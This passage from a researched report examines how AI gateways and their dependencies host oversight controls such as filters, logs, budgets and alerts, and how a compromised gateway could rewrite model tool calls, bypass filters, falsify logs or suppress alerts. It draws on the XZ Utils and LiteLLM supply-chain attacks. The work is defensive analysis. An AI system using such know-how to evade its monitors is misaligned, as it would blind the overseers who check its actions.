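# Can oversight survive a compromised model gateway or dependency?

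## What sits between an application and a model, and which safeguards run there

An AI gateway is software that forwards requests from applications to AI models and returns the models' responses. Organisations install gateways to reach many model providers through a single address and to keep keys, budgets, content filters and logs in one place. Some run the gateway themselves. Others use a relay, a gateway that an outside party runs as a service (several research papers call relays "routers"). Many applications also call models through a software development kit (SDK), a code library that runs inside the application and formats requests and replies. Gateways and SDKs load dependencies, which are pieces of code written by other people and downloaded from public package registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

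Much of the oversight of AI systems now runs in this middle layer. Oversight here means the filters, approvals, logs and monitoring people use to check and limit what an AI system does. Whoever takes control of the software that runs these checks may also be able to decide what the overseers see. The risk is practical, since malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, appeared on PyPI in March 2026 and again in October (Wiz, *Three's a Crowd*, 2026; Wang, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, 2026).

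### One request, there and back

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop. The agent sends a model a request that lists the available tools, carries out the tool calls that come back and includes the results in the next request. If a developer asks it to fix a failing build, the agent assembles the developer's instruction, some of the project's files, the conversation so far and a list of tools, one of which runs commands on the developer's machine. The SDK puts this into the format the provider expects, attaches a credential and opens an encrypted connection to the configured address. Without a gateway, that address belongs to the provider.

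With a gateway, requests pass through it on their way to the model provider, as Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes. The gateway issues each developer a credential, which it uses to identify them. It applies the organisation's access and budget rules, then forwards the request using a different credential, which belongs to the organisation's account with the provider and is shared by all forwarded traffic. The provider may be Anthropic itself or a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. Claude Code's version checks and downloads bypass the gateway and go directly to Anthropic.

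The provider runs the model and returns a response with two parts. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write it as *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text the developer reads and *c* is the tool call, the structured part that tells the agent what to do. For example, *x* might be a sentence explaining that a package is missing, and *c* an instruction to install it. The response travels back through the gateway, the SDK unpacks it, and the agent carries out *c*. Xie and colleagues point out that a coding agent's tool calls have the same authority as the developer whose machine it works on.

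On a direct connection, the agent can assume that *c* came from the model, since nothing else is on the path. Luo and colleagues write this condition as auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1, which holds when model *S* produced *c*. With a gateway in between, the condition may fail, and the agent cannot check it. The agent will run any substitute *c*′ that fits the expected format exactly as it would have run the original. They call this weakness the response-path integrity gap, and it exists even when the gateway behaves correctly, because it comes from the layout of the path.

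### Why encryption leaves the text readable

The connections in this chain use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind ordinary secure websites. TLS protects data between two endpoints, and the gateway is an endpoint. The agent's encrypted session ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request and opens a separate session to the provider. Xie and colleagues explain that the prompt, the response, and every tool input and output exist as plain text inside the gateway for as long as the request lasts. An intruder on the network would have to break the cipher or forge a certificate to read them, but the gateway can read them because the user told the agent to connect to it. The agent's certificate check doesn't help, because it only confirms that the agent has reached the gateway.

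Encrypting requests all the way from agent to provider would close the gap, but the gateway could then no longer filter their content. Luo and colleagues note that a relay must read certain fields to route a request. A content filter must also read the text. The access an organisation needs to enforce its policies at a gateway would therefore also let an attacker there read and rewrite the text. One way around this is to handle the readable text only inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator cannot access. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, then shows the user which code is running there.

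An SDK runs inside the application, so it handles requests before encryption and responses after decryption, and no network protection applies to it. LiteLLM is available as both a Python SDK and a self-hosted gateway. LiteLLM recommends the gateway when several people or applications send requests, or when an organisation needs spending records, central logs or filters. A compromised LiteLLM package can therefore be inside the application or in a gateway between the application and the model.

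### How widely organisations use gateways

Good figures exist for the spread of particular products, and rather weaker ones for how much model traffic passes through gateways in general.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data in March 2026. By September its figure was roughly a third, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). These figures measure presence rather than use, since the software may be there as a library or because another program pulled it in. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, put the Python package at more than 95 million downloads a month at the time of the March attack. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives over 240 million downloads of the ready-to-run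 server version from Docker Hub. Neither number is close to a count of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

Fu and colleagues report that OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. Datadog, a monitoring company, reports in *State of AI Engineering* that more than 70% of the organisations in its data, which covers over a thousand customers, used three or more models. Datadog recommends a gateway for managing them but does not count how many organisations have one.

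Luo and colleagues took the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, selected the 25 interactive agents and front ends where a custom address would make sense, and found that 23 of them accept the user's own credentials or a custom endpoint. In their abstract, they describe a configuration "used by roughly 88%" of mainstream agents. But 23 of 25 is 92%, and they counted agents that support the configuration, which is weak evidence of how many people turn it on. The sample also favours applications that work with relays, because it was drawn from those popular on one. The survey does show that a gateway can be placed in front of most of the popular agents without changing the agent.

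### What a gateway checks, and what a compromise takes away

Gateway products offer similar functions. LiteLLM lists access control, spending records, filters and logging. Anthropic gives a similar list for gateways that organisations put in front of Claude Code, and says it does not endorse, maintain or audit other companies' gateways. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a gateway in beta that authenticates each caller, enforces policies and traces each call.

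The gateway first checks each request against its access rules. A LiteLLM administrator gives each user, team or project a "virtual key" with its own permitted models, budget and rate limit, while the provider's real key stays on the server. An attacker who controls the server can use the real key without a virtual key, or let in callers whom the rules exclude. These requests look to the provider like ordinary requests from the organisation, because they carry the organisation's one credential.

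LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes prompt filters that look for things such as personal data or attempts to manipulate the model. An administrator can have a filter run before the request goes out, after the response arrives, or alongside the model call, in which case the gateway holds back the response until the check finishes. Another setting scans only the logged text, so the filter records its results but never blocks anything. Several of the filters are services from outside vendors, but an attacker who controls the gateway can bypass them without touching the vendor's service, because the gateway determines whether to call the vendor, which text to send, and what to do with the result. The gateway returns a header naming the filters it applied, but the attacker could falsify that too.

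Even without an attack, a filter can miss content because of how it is configured. LiteLLM lets administrators exempt system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) and tool call results from some filters. They can also limit a filter to streamed requests, which leaves other requests unscanned by that filter. An overseer who knows only that a filter is on therefore can't tell how much it scans.

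The gateway enforces spending limits by recording the cost of each request and refusing any that would exceed a budget. A compromised gateway can record too little or stop refusing requests. The organisation can at least check the gateway's total against the provider's bill, but the bill can't show which developer's key was responsible for a discrepancy, because only the gateway recorded which key made each request.

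Investigators rely on logs after an incident, but the logs often lack information they need. LiteLLM's administrative interface lets an overseer look up each request's cost, duration, team, key and model. Storing prompts and responses in the spending log is optional, and the option was off by default when LiteLLM introduced it. According to LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features*, an administrator must also switch on the audit log that records changes to teams and keys. So on default settings, even an uncompromised gateway's spending log could confirm that a request took place but not show whether someone had changed its wording. Many organisations send logs to an outside system such as Datadog, which protects existing entries from a later intruder. But new entries still come from the gateway, and if it writes a false one, the outside system will preserve it. A tamper-evident log, which uses cryptographic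 links between entries to reveal later changes or deletions, would also preserve a false entry.

Alerts are the most fragile of these safeguards. LiteLLM's *Alerting / Webhooks* describes notifications for slow, hanging and failed calls, budget overruns, database errors and provider outages. It advises organisations to monitor the gateway's availability, and any gaps in its metrics, from outside, because a gateway that has stopped "cannot reliably send its own outage alert". This works well when the gateway goes silent, but an attacker would more likely keep it running normally and suppress one kind of alert, so the service would look healthy from outside. Some useful alerts are also off by default, including the one sent when a new virtual key is created.

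### What the provider sees, and what stays on the agent's machine

Model providers run their own monitoring for abuse and security, and compromising a customer's gateway does not give an attacker control of that monitoring. But a provider can examine only the requests it receives and the responses its model generates. If the gateway alters the developer's prompt, the provider receives the altered version and has no reason to suspect there was another. If the gateway alters a tool call on the way back, the provider's records contain the harmless original. The provider has no record of requests that the gateway answers itself or sends to another provider.

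Coding agents commonly keep a transcript of each session on the developer's machine, and the command history and version control add further traces. These record the response as it arrived and the action that followed, which the provider lacks. In their experiments with coding agents, Fu and colleagues separately observe the response the provider produced, the response the router delivered and the action the agent carried out, which people ordinarily treat as one thing. Comparing the provider's record with the developer's would reveal a change made in the gateway. The agent cannot currently make this check itself because, as Luo and colleagues note, providers attach nothing to a response that would let it verify where a tool call came from.

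Approval prompts also run on the agent's machine, and they are somewhat more reliable than the gateway's checks when the gateway is compromised. A developer who must approve each command sees the command that will run, whether the model or the gateway wrote it. But the developer assumes the model suggested it and judges it accordingly, and the gateway may also have rewritten the explanation shown beside it. Fu and colleagues say that most users of coding agents let them act without step-by-step confirmation.

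### A hostile package, a hostile operator and an honest fault

"Compromised gateway" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In one case, the operator is honest but a hostile package is running beside or inside the gateway, usually because an update or a dependency brought it in. This happened with the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, version 1.107.0. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that its code ran whenever any Python program started on the affected machine, whether or not that program used LiteLLM, and that it collected passwords and keys, including the provider keys in the gateway's database. It also set up a backdoor. The package was downloaded about 49,000 times before it was removed, according to Wiz, as cited by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target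 users*. Here the operator is also a victim and wants to find out about the compromise. But the hostile code may have reached a developer's laptop as easily as a server, and on the laptop it can also reach the local records.

A hostile operator is a harder problem because the attacker runs the gateway. Xie and colleagues assume an operator who can run any code in the router, read and change its databases, watch all the traffic and choose which account serves each request. They assume the provider and the model are honest. Checking the gateway's software for tampering doesn't help here, since the operator can publish one version and run another, and a relay's users never install the software anyway. The operator doesn't directly control the agent's machine or the provider, but everything sent between them passes through the gateway.

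In the remaining situation there is no attacker, but a faulty gateway may drop part of a request, skip a filter or write a secret into a log. Its records are probably not deliberately falsified, but the same faulty software produces them, so they may repeat its mistake. A fault can also lead to one of the other situations if an attacker exploits it. Expert Insights reported that in September 2026 Wiz described flaws in LiteLLM that let outsiders bypass its login check and run code with full privileges, and that nearly one in ten publicly reachable installations still accepted the default key. Someone who exploited these weaknesses would have had most of the powers of a hostile operator, without the real operator knowing.

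### What the package defences can establish

Most defences against hostile packages cover one stage of software distribution, from developers to users. Programmers write source code, which anyone can read if the project is open source. A build process turns the code into a package. A person or an automated process uploads the package to a registry, and users' machines download and install it. Users run the package, but very few compare it with the source. The Mozilla.ai post on the March attack singles out this mismatch between source and package as the danger.

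Hash pinning works at the last step, when a package is installed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The developer records the hash of each package, and the installer then refuses any file that does not match. pip, the standard Python installer, has a mode that requires a hash for every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. Pinning protects a developer who keeps the same package versions. At the next upgrade, the developer has to record new hashes, normally those of whatever files are in the registry at that time.

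A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact file. The signature doesn't show whether the holder was the right person or looked at the contents before signing.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a package was produced. It typically lists the source repository, the exact source version, the build process and the hash of the resulting file. The best-known scheme for grading these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing keys out of reach of the build steps the project defines, so that a malicious build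 script cannot forge its own record. All three levels cover the build and not the source code, so an accurate record of a build from malicious source meets the requirements.

Trusted Publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, protects the upload step. Before it, maintainers usually stored a long-lived token, and anyone with a copy could publish new versions. With Trusted Publishing, the project registers a specific automated workflow. The workflow proves its identity to the registry each time and receives a credential that expires within minutes, so there is much less worth stealing. However, any old token the project still has will work until someone revokes it.

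A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Outsiders can then check the published package against the public source without trusting the publisher's build machines. The check requires someone to do the rebuild, and many projects need considerable work before the files match, because details as small as a timestamp will make them differ.

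| Defence | What a developer can establish with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash pinning | Is this the same file whose hash I recorded? | Was that file safe when I recorded it? |
| Signature | Did the holder of this key approve this file? | Had someone else got control of the key? |
| Provenance attestation | Which build process made this file, and from which recorded source? | Did the maintainers intend that source and those build steps? |
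| Trusted Publishing | Did the upload come from the workflow that the project registered? | Who set the workflow running, and on what code? |
| Reproducible build | Does the package match the public source? | Is there anything malicious in the source? |

None of the five defences checks whether the code is harmless. Xie and colleagues make the same point about remote attestation, which proves which code is running, but someone else must still review that code. According to Cornelißen, LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious October release, so the signature correctly confirmed the release's origin but did not protect users. The defences also help only people who install the software themselves, because a relay's customers have no package to check.

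### Four questions for every case

The safeguards that are beyond an attacker's reach depend on what the attacker controls. A stolen publishing token, a build pipeline, a relay's server and a developer's laptop each give access to different parts of the path between the application and the model.

What an attacker could have altered from a gateway is a separate question from what the attacker did alter, and accounts of such attacks easily present the first as the second. Malicious code with full access to a gateway could in principle rewrite tool calls or switch off filters, but the LiteLLM code of October 2026 is known to have stolen credentials and left a backdoor. A gateway that keeps no copy of prompts and responses will hold no evidence of tampering whether or not any took place, so a lack of evidence there does not show that nothing was altered.

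A safeguard worked if a filter, a signature check or a provider's monitoring detected the compromise, but not if a stranger came across it while looking into a crash.

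## XZ Utils, 2024: malicious code that was missing from the public source

XZ Utils is a free compression package that Linux distributions use, among other things, to unpack source code. Two of its releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor, and part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the project's public repository. The attack did not involve AI. The attacker was one of the project's maintainers, so checks on keys and uploads would not have flagged the releases. People still disagree about whether reproducible builds would have exposed the backdoor.

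### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The attacker used the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch to October 2021. That patch was harmless, and the ones that followed apparently were too, including one that seemed to fix a reproducible-build problem. At the time, Lasse Collin ran XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake, since many of their email addresses never appeared anywhere else.

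By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 built and published a release for the first time, all without anyone needing to steal a password or key.

### What was in the archive and what was in the repository

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added most of the malicious code to the public repository, disguised as sample files for testing the decompressor. Reviewers had little reason to look inside these files, because a compression project needs odd and damaged files for its tests. The hidden code did nothing unless a modified build script extracted it. Jia Tan put that script only in the release archives (often called tarballs), the packed copies of the source that a project publishes with each version, so anyone who built XZ Utils from the repository got a clean program.

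Release archives normally contain files that are not in the repository. Maintainers often generate build scripts and manual pages in advance so that users need fewer tools. Cox points out that the XZ archive contained many legitimate files of this kind, so one more did not look suspicious.

The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine. Debian and several other distributions had modified SSH to work with systemd, which manages background services, and systemd's library loaded XZ's library, liblzma. SSH doesn't use liblzma directly, so the attacker reached SSH through a dependency of a dependency, and could run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

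### A slow login

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian systems were using too much processor time. His disclosure of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), gives an example in which a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. At first he thought someone had compromised Debian's package, but he then traced the problem to XZ itself.

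The Valgrind errors had already worried other people when, according to Cox, they appeared on Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, and the next day replaced the hidden files with versions that avoided the errors. An automated test had in effect found the backdoor, but the attacker was responsible for explaining the result. Freund later found it because he kept investigating a half-second delay, without help from any safeguard against malicious packages.

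The backdoor had not spread far by then. Debian had put the affected versions into its unstable and testing branches, and Red Hat found them in Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta, all of which are development versions. Linux Compatible also lists notices from Arch, Gentoo and Kali. Not every system with an affected version had a working backdoor, because the script acted only during builds of Debian or RPM packages for common 64-bit PC processors, and Arch and Gentoo did not link SSH to systemd's library. Bruce Schneier writes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that no one has seen any code sent through the backdoor, which might have shown what the attacker meant to do with it. The attacker could have stolen encryption keys, but nobody observed this.

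Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, and Collin published clean releases on 29 May. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in several Debian container images on Docker Hub, according to Wikipedia's article *XZ Utils backdoor*. Debian's developers declined to remove the images, describing them as historical artifacts.

### Why a valid signature did not help

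In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious archives. Anyone who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that an XZ Utils maintainer had approved the file. The signatures later helped distinguish Jia Tan's archives from Collin's.

Hash pinning didn't catch the malicious code either. NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds each package from a written recipe, had recorded the hash of the 5.6.0 archive in its recipe for XZ Utils. The hash matched because the builders received exactly the file that Jia Tan had uploaded.

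### How independent parties check a build

Reproducible builds let outsiders check the step from source to finished package. Levsen (2026) describes in *reproduce.debian.net* how this works for Debian, which records the tools and versions it uses each time it builds a package. A rebuilder, meaning anyone who repeats the build to check it, uses this record to recreate the build environment, builds the package from the same source and computes the hash of the result. If the hash matches that of the published package, the two files are the same.

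Suppose two rebuilders, A and B, who don't know each other, check one package. Clean source gives a file whose fingerprint starts with 4c07. These invented cases show what they might find:

| What happened | Published package | Rebuilder A | Rebuilder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the publisher's build machine | 91be | 4c07 | 4c07 |
| B's machine wrote a different timestamp into the file | 4c07 | 4c07 | d2a3 |
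| Someone tampered with the source archive that all three used | 91be | 91be | 91be |

If the publisher's build machine is compromised, A and B match each other but not the published file. Reproducible builds handle this situation best. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) mentions an attack of this type on ultralytics, a computer-vision package, in which attackers hijacked the build workflow and added a cryptocurrency miner to the packages on PyPI. A rebuild on a clean machine would not have contained the miner.

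The timestamp case also produces one harmless mismatch. A mismatch is just a reason to compare the files, and B would see that only a date differs. With several rebuilders, a user can also refuse to install anything unless a certain number of them agree. Debian's repro-threshold package adds such threshold checks to apt, its installer (Debian, 2026).

If the source archive has been tampered with, every rebuilt copy has the same fingerprint and the same backdoor. This would have happened with XZ because distributions treated the release archive as the source, so rebuilding from it would have repeated the malicious build step. XZ's builds were reproducible. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the package from 17 snapshots of NixOS's package collection between 2017 and 2023 and got identical files each time.

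### Comparing the archive with the repository

A check on XZ therefore had to involve the repository as well. The obvious method, comparing the archive with the repository file by file, would have shown the altered build script, but also every generated file, as it would in most other projects that publish such archives. Malka cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl and regards the extra files as a feature. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, calls auditing all these differences "hard and boring work for humans" and would rather people spent the time on the actual source.

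Projects can reduce the work by making the archive itself reproducible, as the PostgreSQL database project has done. Outsiders can then regenerate the archive from the repository and check that the hashes match. Each project has to adopt this practice, and Malka expects adoption to be slow. Projects can also leave the generated files out. Reproducible Builds (2024), a project that develops and promotes these techniques, noted in its April report that the small library libntlm had started to publish archives containing only source. The developer kpcyrd, quoted in the same report, thinks distributions should skip release archives and build from snapshots of the repository.

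That isn't always possible. NixOS needs XZ while it is still building its basic tools, and the program that generates XZ's build scripts depends on XZ. The release archive avoids this circular dependency because it includes ready-made scripts. Malka proposes building XZ from the archive as before, building it again later from the repository, and comparing the two results. Generated manual pages and scripts don't matter in this comparison unless they change the finished program.

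Malka tried the method on the backdoored version 5.6.1, and the two copies of liblzma were identical because the malicious script did nothing on NixOS, which was not one of its targets. When Malka changed the build to activate the backdoor, the copies differed, and the one from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The method can find tampering that affects the program being tested, but not malicious code that stays inactive in that build. Malka concedes in a footnote that the article's title is "a little bit catchy" for this reason. On Debian or Fedora, where the backdoor was active, the same comparison should have shown a difference.

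A comparison on Arch Linux gave a similar result. On 28 March, Arch had switched to building version 5.6.1 from the repository. Patrakov (2024) compared the machine code in liblzma from before and after the switch, found no difference, and concluded that Arch had probably never shipped a working backdoor. He credited the Reproducible Builds project with making the analysis easy.

### Would it have stopped the attack?

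Malka and the sceptics agree about most of the technical facts but disagree about what Jia Tan would have done if distributions had been making such comparisons.

In a Debian mailing-list discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing part there too. In *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur (2024), a reader of the news site LWN, thought that nobody would have noticed the code in the repository, and that the mismatch between the repository and the archive had made it easier to spot. The hidden test files support this view, because they were in the public repository for almost five weeks before Freund's discovery and no reviewer objected.

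Someone replied to Bernat that more developers now build and test from the repository than from archives, so someone might have run into the problem sooner had it been there. Another LWN reader answered mdeslaur that the attacker could have chosen either place and presumably chose the archive because it seemed less likely to attract attention. This guess is reasonable, but it doesn't show that reviewers would have caught the script in the repository.

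Comparing the release archive with the repository would have caught the attack as Jia Tan carried it out, at least on the targeted distributions. It would also force a future attacker to put all the code in the repository, where each change has a date and an author, although someone would still have to read the changes. The sceptics are right that the comparison doesn't help when both contain the same malicious code, and that reproducible builds alone would not have flagged XZ.

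Reproducible builds did help during the clean-up. Debian had compiled other software on machines with the bad version of XZ installed, and people worried that the backdoor might have altered those packages too. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported in March that Vagrant Cascadian had rebuilt recent Debian security updates and that everything tested by then was bit-for-bit identical to the published packages. Rebuilding could show whether the packages had been altered because the source of those updates was not in doubt.

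### How much software can outsiders rebuild?

Debian is well ahead of the registries that most AI software comes from. In Levsen's figures from May 2026, independent rebuilds matched 95.6% of the packages Debian distributes for its stable release, trixie, and 97.2% for the next release, forky. Both figures cover only packages specific to ordinary 64-bit PCs. Reproducible Builds also runs a harsher test that deliberately varies the build conditions, and 95.4% of forky's packages passed in June 2026.

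Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the testing branch if they can't be reproduced, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. According to Levsen, maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that fail may stay for now. Levsen also wants more people to run rebuilders, since only five or six installations check Debian and users shouldn't have to trust any one of them.

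Debian compiles packages on its own machines and keeps the build records, whereas PyPI and npm accept finished files that maintainers have built wherever they like. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, therefore distinguish a reproducible package from a verifiable one. To verify a package, an outsider must also be able to find out which source, tools and instructions went into it. Their system built each package twice, and the two copies were identical for 93% to 100% of packages, depending on the registry. The larger difficulty is therefore recovering the original source, tools and instructions.

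Dietrich and White used two automatic rebuilding tools, Macaron and Google's oss-rebuild, on 10,449 popular PyPI releases that contain only Python code. Macaron produced a package for 68.0% of the releases and oss-rebuild for 56.5%. Only 15.4% of Macaron's packages and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published ones. Dietrich and White then wrote a program that ignores differences they judge harmless, such as comments or the name of the build tool. Among rebuilds whose source they could match to the published package, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's.

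Published rates often leave out packages that failed to build. The table instead gives shares of all the packages the researchers tried to rebuild, calculated from their counts for the registries.

| Packages | Measured by | Identical | Identical, or different only in ways judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, 64-bit PC | Levsen | 97% | not measured |
| PyPI, popular, Python code only | Dietrich and White | 10–11% | 34–42% |
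| PyPI, without provenance | Solarin and colleagues | not separated here | 32% |
| npm, without provenance | Solarin and colleagues | not separated here | 27% |

The two studies used different samples and different definitions of a harmless difference, but their PyPI results are fairly close. Both probably make the registries look better than they are, because Dietrich and White chose popular packages, and Solarin and colleagues left out packages with no public repository (15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry).

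With rates this low, a mismatch on PyPI is poor evidence of an attack. Dietrich and White warn that flagging every mismatch would produce so many false alarms that engineers would stop reading them.

When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same npm packages with and without using their provenance attestations, the attestations raised the share verified by 3.6 percentage points at most. Among all the npm packages they managed to rebuild, 73.2% of those with provenance passed verification, against 52.9% of those without, but projects that adopt provenance seem to have tidier builds anyway. An attestation can also point to the wrong source, because some workflows change the code after they start. For example, the attestation for version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun named the commit that had triggered the release, and Macaron's rebuild from that commit produced version 1.5.1.

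### AI packages with compiled files

Many Python packages include parts written in C, C++, Rust or CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips), which the maintainers compile before publishing. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases with compiled parts because neither rebuilding tool handles them, so their figures leave out much of the software that does the heavy computation in AI. Solarin and colleagues included such packages and found that they passed far less often than pure Python ones. Compiled output varies with the exact compiler, its settings and the platform, and a comparison program can't simply ignore the resulting differences.

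These packages are also the ones that most need a rebuild. A reviewer can compare a Python file in a package directly with the one in the repository, but has to build the source before checking compiled code this way. The enclave images in AEGIS, a proposed gateway whose operator cannot read or change the traffic, also have to be built before they can be compared.

Compiled programs can still be reproducible. Debian's 97.2% includes many of them, and Debian achieves that rate by controlling the build machines and recording the tools. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, found that 98.28% of the Python packages in NixOS's collection were reproducible in April 2023. That figure covers NixOS's own builds, not the files on PyPI, but it suggests that the main obstacle is how maintainers build and record packages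 rather than the Python language.

Although LiteLLM's releases in Dietrich and White's sample counted as pure Python, oss-rebuild could not handle the build system of version 1.83.13, and Macaron failed on a test release of 1.84.0 because a required build tool was unavailable. Neither failure suggests tampering, but a developer checking those releases with the same tools would have had to work out the build by hand.

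## LiteLLM, March 2026: releases uploaded with a stolen token

On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. As with XZ Utils, the malicious code was missing from the public source. Unlike in the XZ case, the attackers were outsiders. PyPI received the first report after 79 minutes, while the XZ backdoor went unreported for about five weeks.

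*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) describes LiteLLM as a single format for calling more than 100 model APIs. An organisation that runs LiteLLM as a gateway gives it a working key for each provider the organisation uses, and often a database password, so one theft can expose many accounts. LiteLLM was still widely used after the incident. pepy.tech's *litellm* page shows 114 million downloads in the 30 days to 5 December 2026.

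The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, seem to have reached LiteLLM through a tool it used, not because they set out to attack AI software. The security company CloudSEK, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, concluded that the group never targeted LiteLLM directly.

### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The tool was Trivy, a free scanner for known weaknesses in software, made by the company Aqua Security. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first theft to late February, when attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated build setup and stole a privileged access token. Trivy's developers disclosed this on 1 March and replaced their credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used access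 they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of a companion tool, so that projects set to use an old version received malicious code.

Aqua Security removed the malicious release after about three hours, but the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions as Docker images on 22 March.

The malicious Trivy stole passwords and keys from the machine it ran on, but it also ran the normal scan, so developers saw the output they expected. Trend Micro, a security company, points out that security tools in a build system have the same access as the tools that deploy software.

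*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in the company's build system. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for the publishing step. Those credentials were long-lived, and the build installed Trivy without specifying a version. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including the PyPI publishing token, cloud credentials and keys for dozens of model providers.

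How the token got out is less certain than most accounts suggest. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko infer from LiteLLM's build script that it automatically installed the malicious Trivy release. But Boost Security examined build logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version, 0.69.3, in every run it sampled. Its researchers think a developer or another build job may have downloaded the malicious version from GitHub or as a Docker image. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who pulled certain Trivy images between 19 and 23 March, which leaves plenty of time for such a download. According to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline*, investigators have not reconstructed the exact build run.

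The evidence that one group carried out both attacks is stronger. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found the same backdoor script in earlier TeamPCP attacks, and the attackers wrote the group's name across LiteLLM's repositories. PyPI and LiteLLM both attribute the token's theft to Trivy, and no one has published a better explanation.

### A frozen laptop

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, without going through LiteLLM's release process. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine.

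Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, received LiteLLM 1.82.8 six minutes after its upload because a plugin in his code editor depended on it and fetched the newest version. Because of a bug, the malware started a new Python program that started the malware again, and this loop froze his laptop with about 11,000 processes. McMahon forced a restart at 11:09, which interrupted the installation of a backdoor. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the investigation that followed.

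McMahon then asked Claude Code what had happened. Its first answer was that a runaway Claude Code session was responsible and that the suspicious commands were not malware. He kept asking, and by 11:40 it had found the malicious file inside the LiteLLM package. He downloaded a fresh copy in an isolated environment, confirmed it contained the same file, and emailed PyPI at 11:58. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug.

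Another user had posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. At 12:49 the attackers closed it using Dholakia's GitHub account, which they had taken over. They also flooded it with spam. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments were stock phrases, such as thanks for a helpful answer. Many of the 123 accounts that posted them belonged to real developers, whose logins the attackers had probably stolen.

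The project's own page showed a closed report and a stream of cheerful comments. The attackers did not control PyPI's reporting channel, where 13 users reported the package. Of the safeguards, this channel most clearly worked, though it depended on people noticing the malware after it had run.

### How long the packages were online

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes from 10:39. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installations. PyPI's figures fit this timeline:

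| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | A user posts a warning on GitHub |
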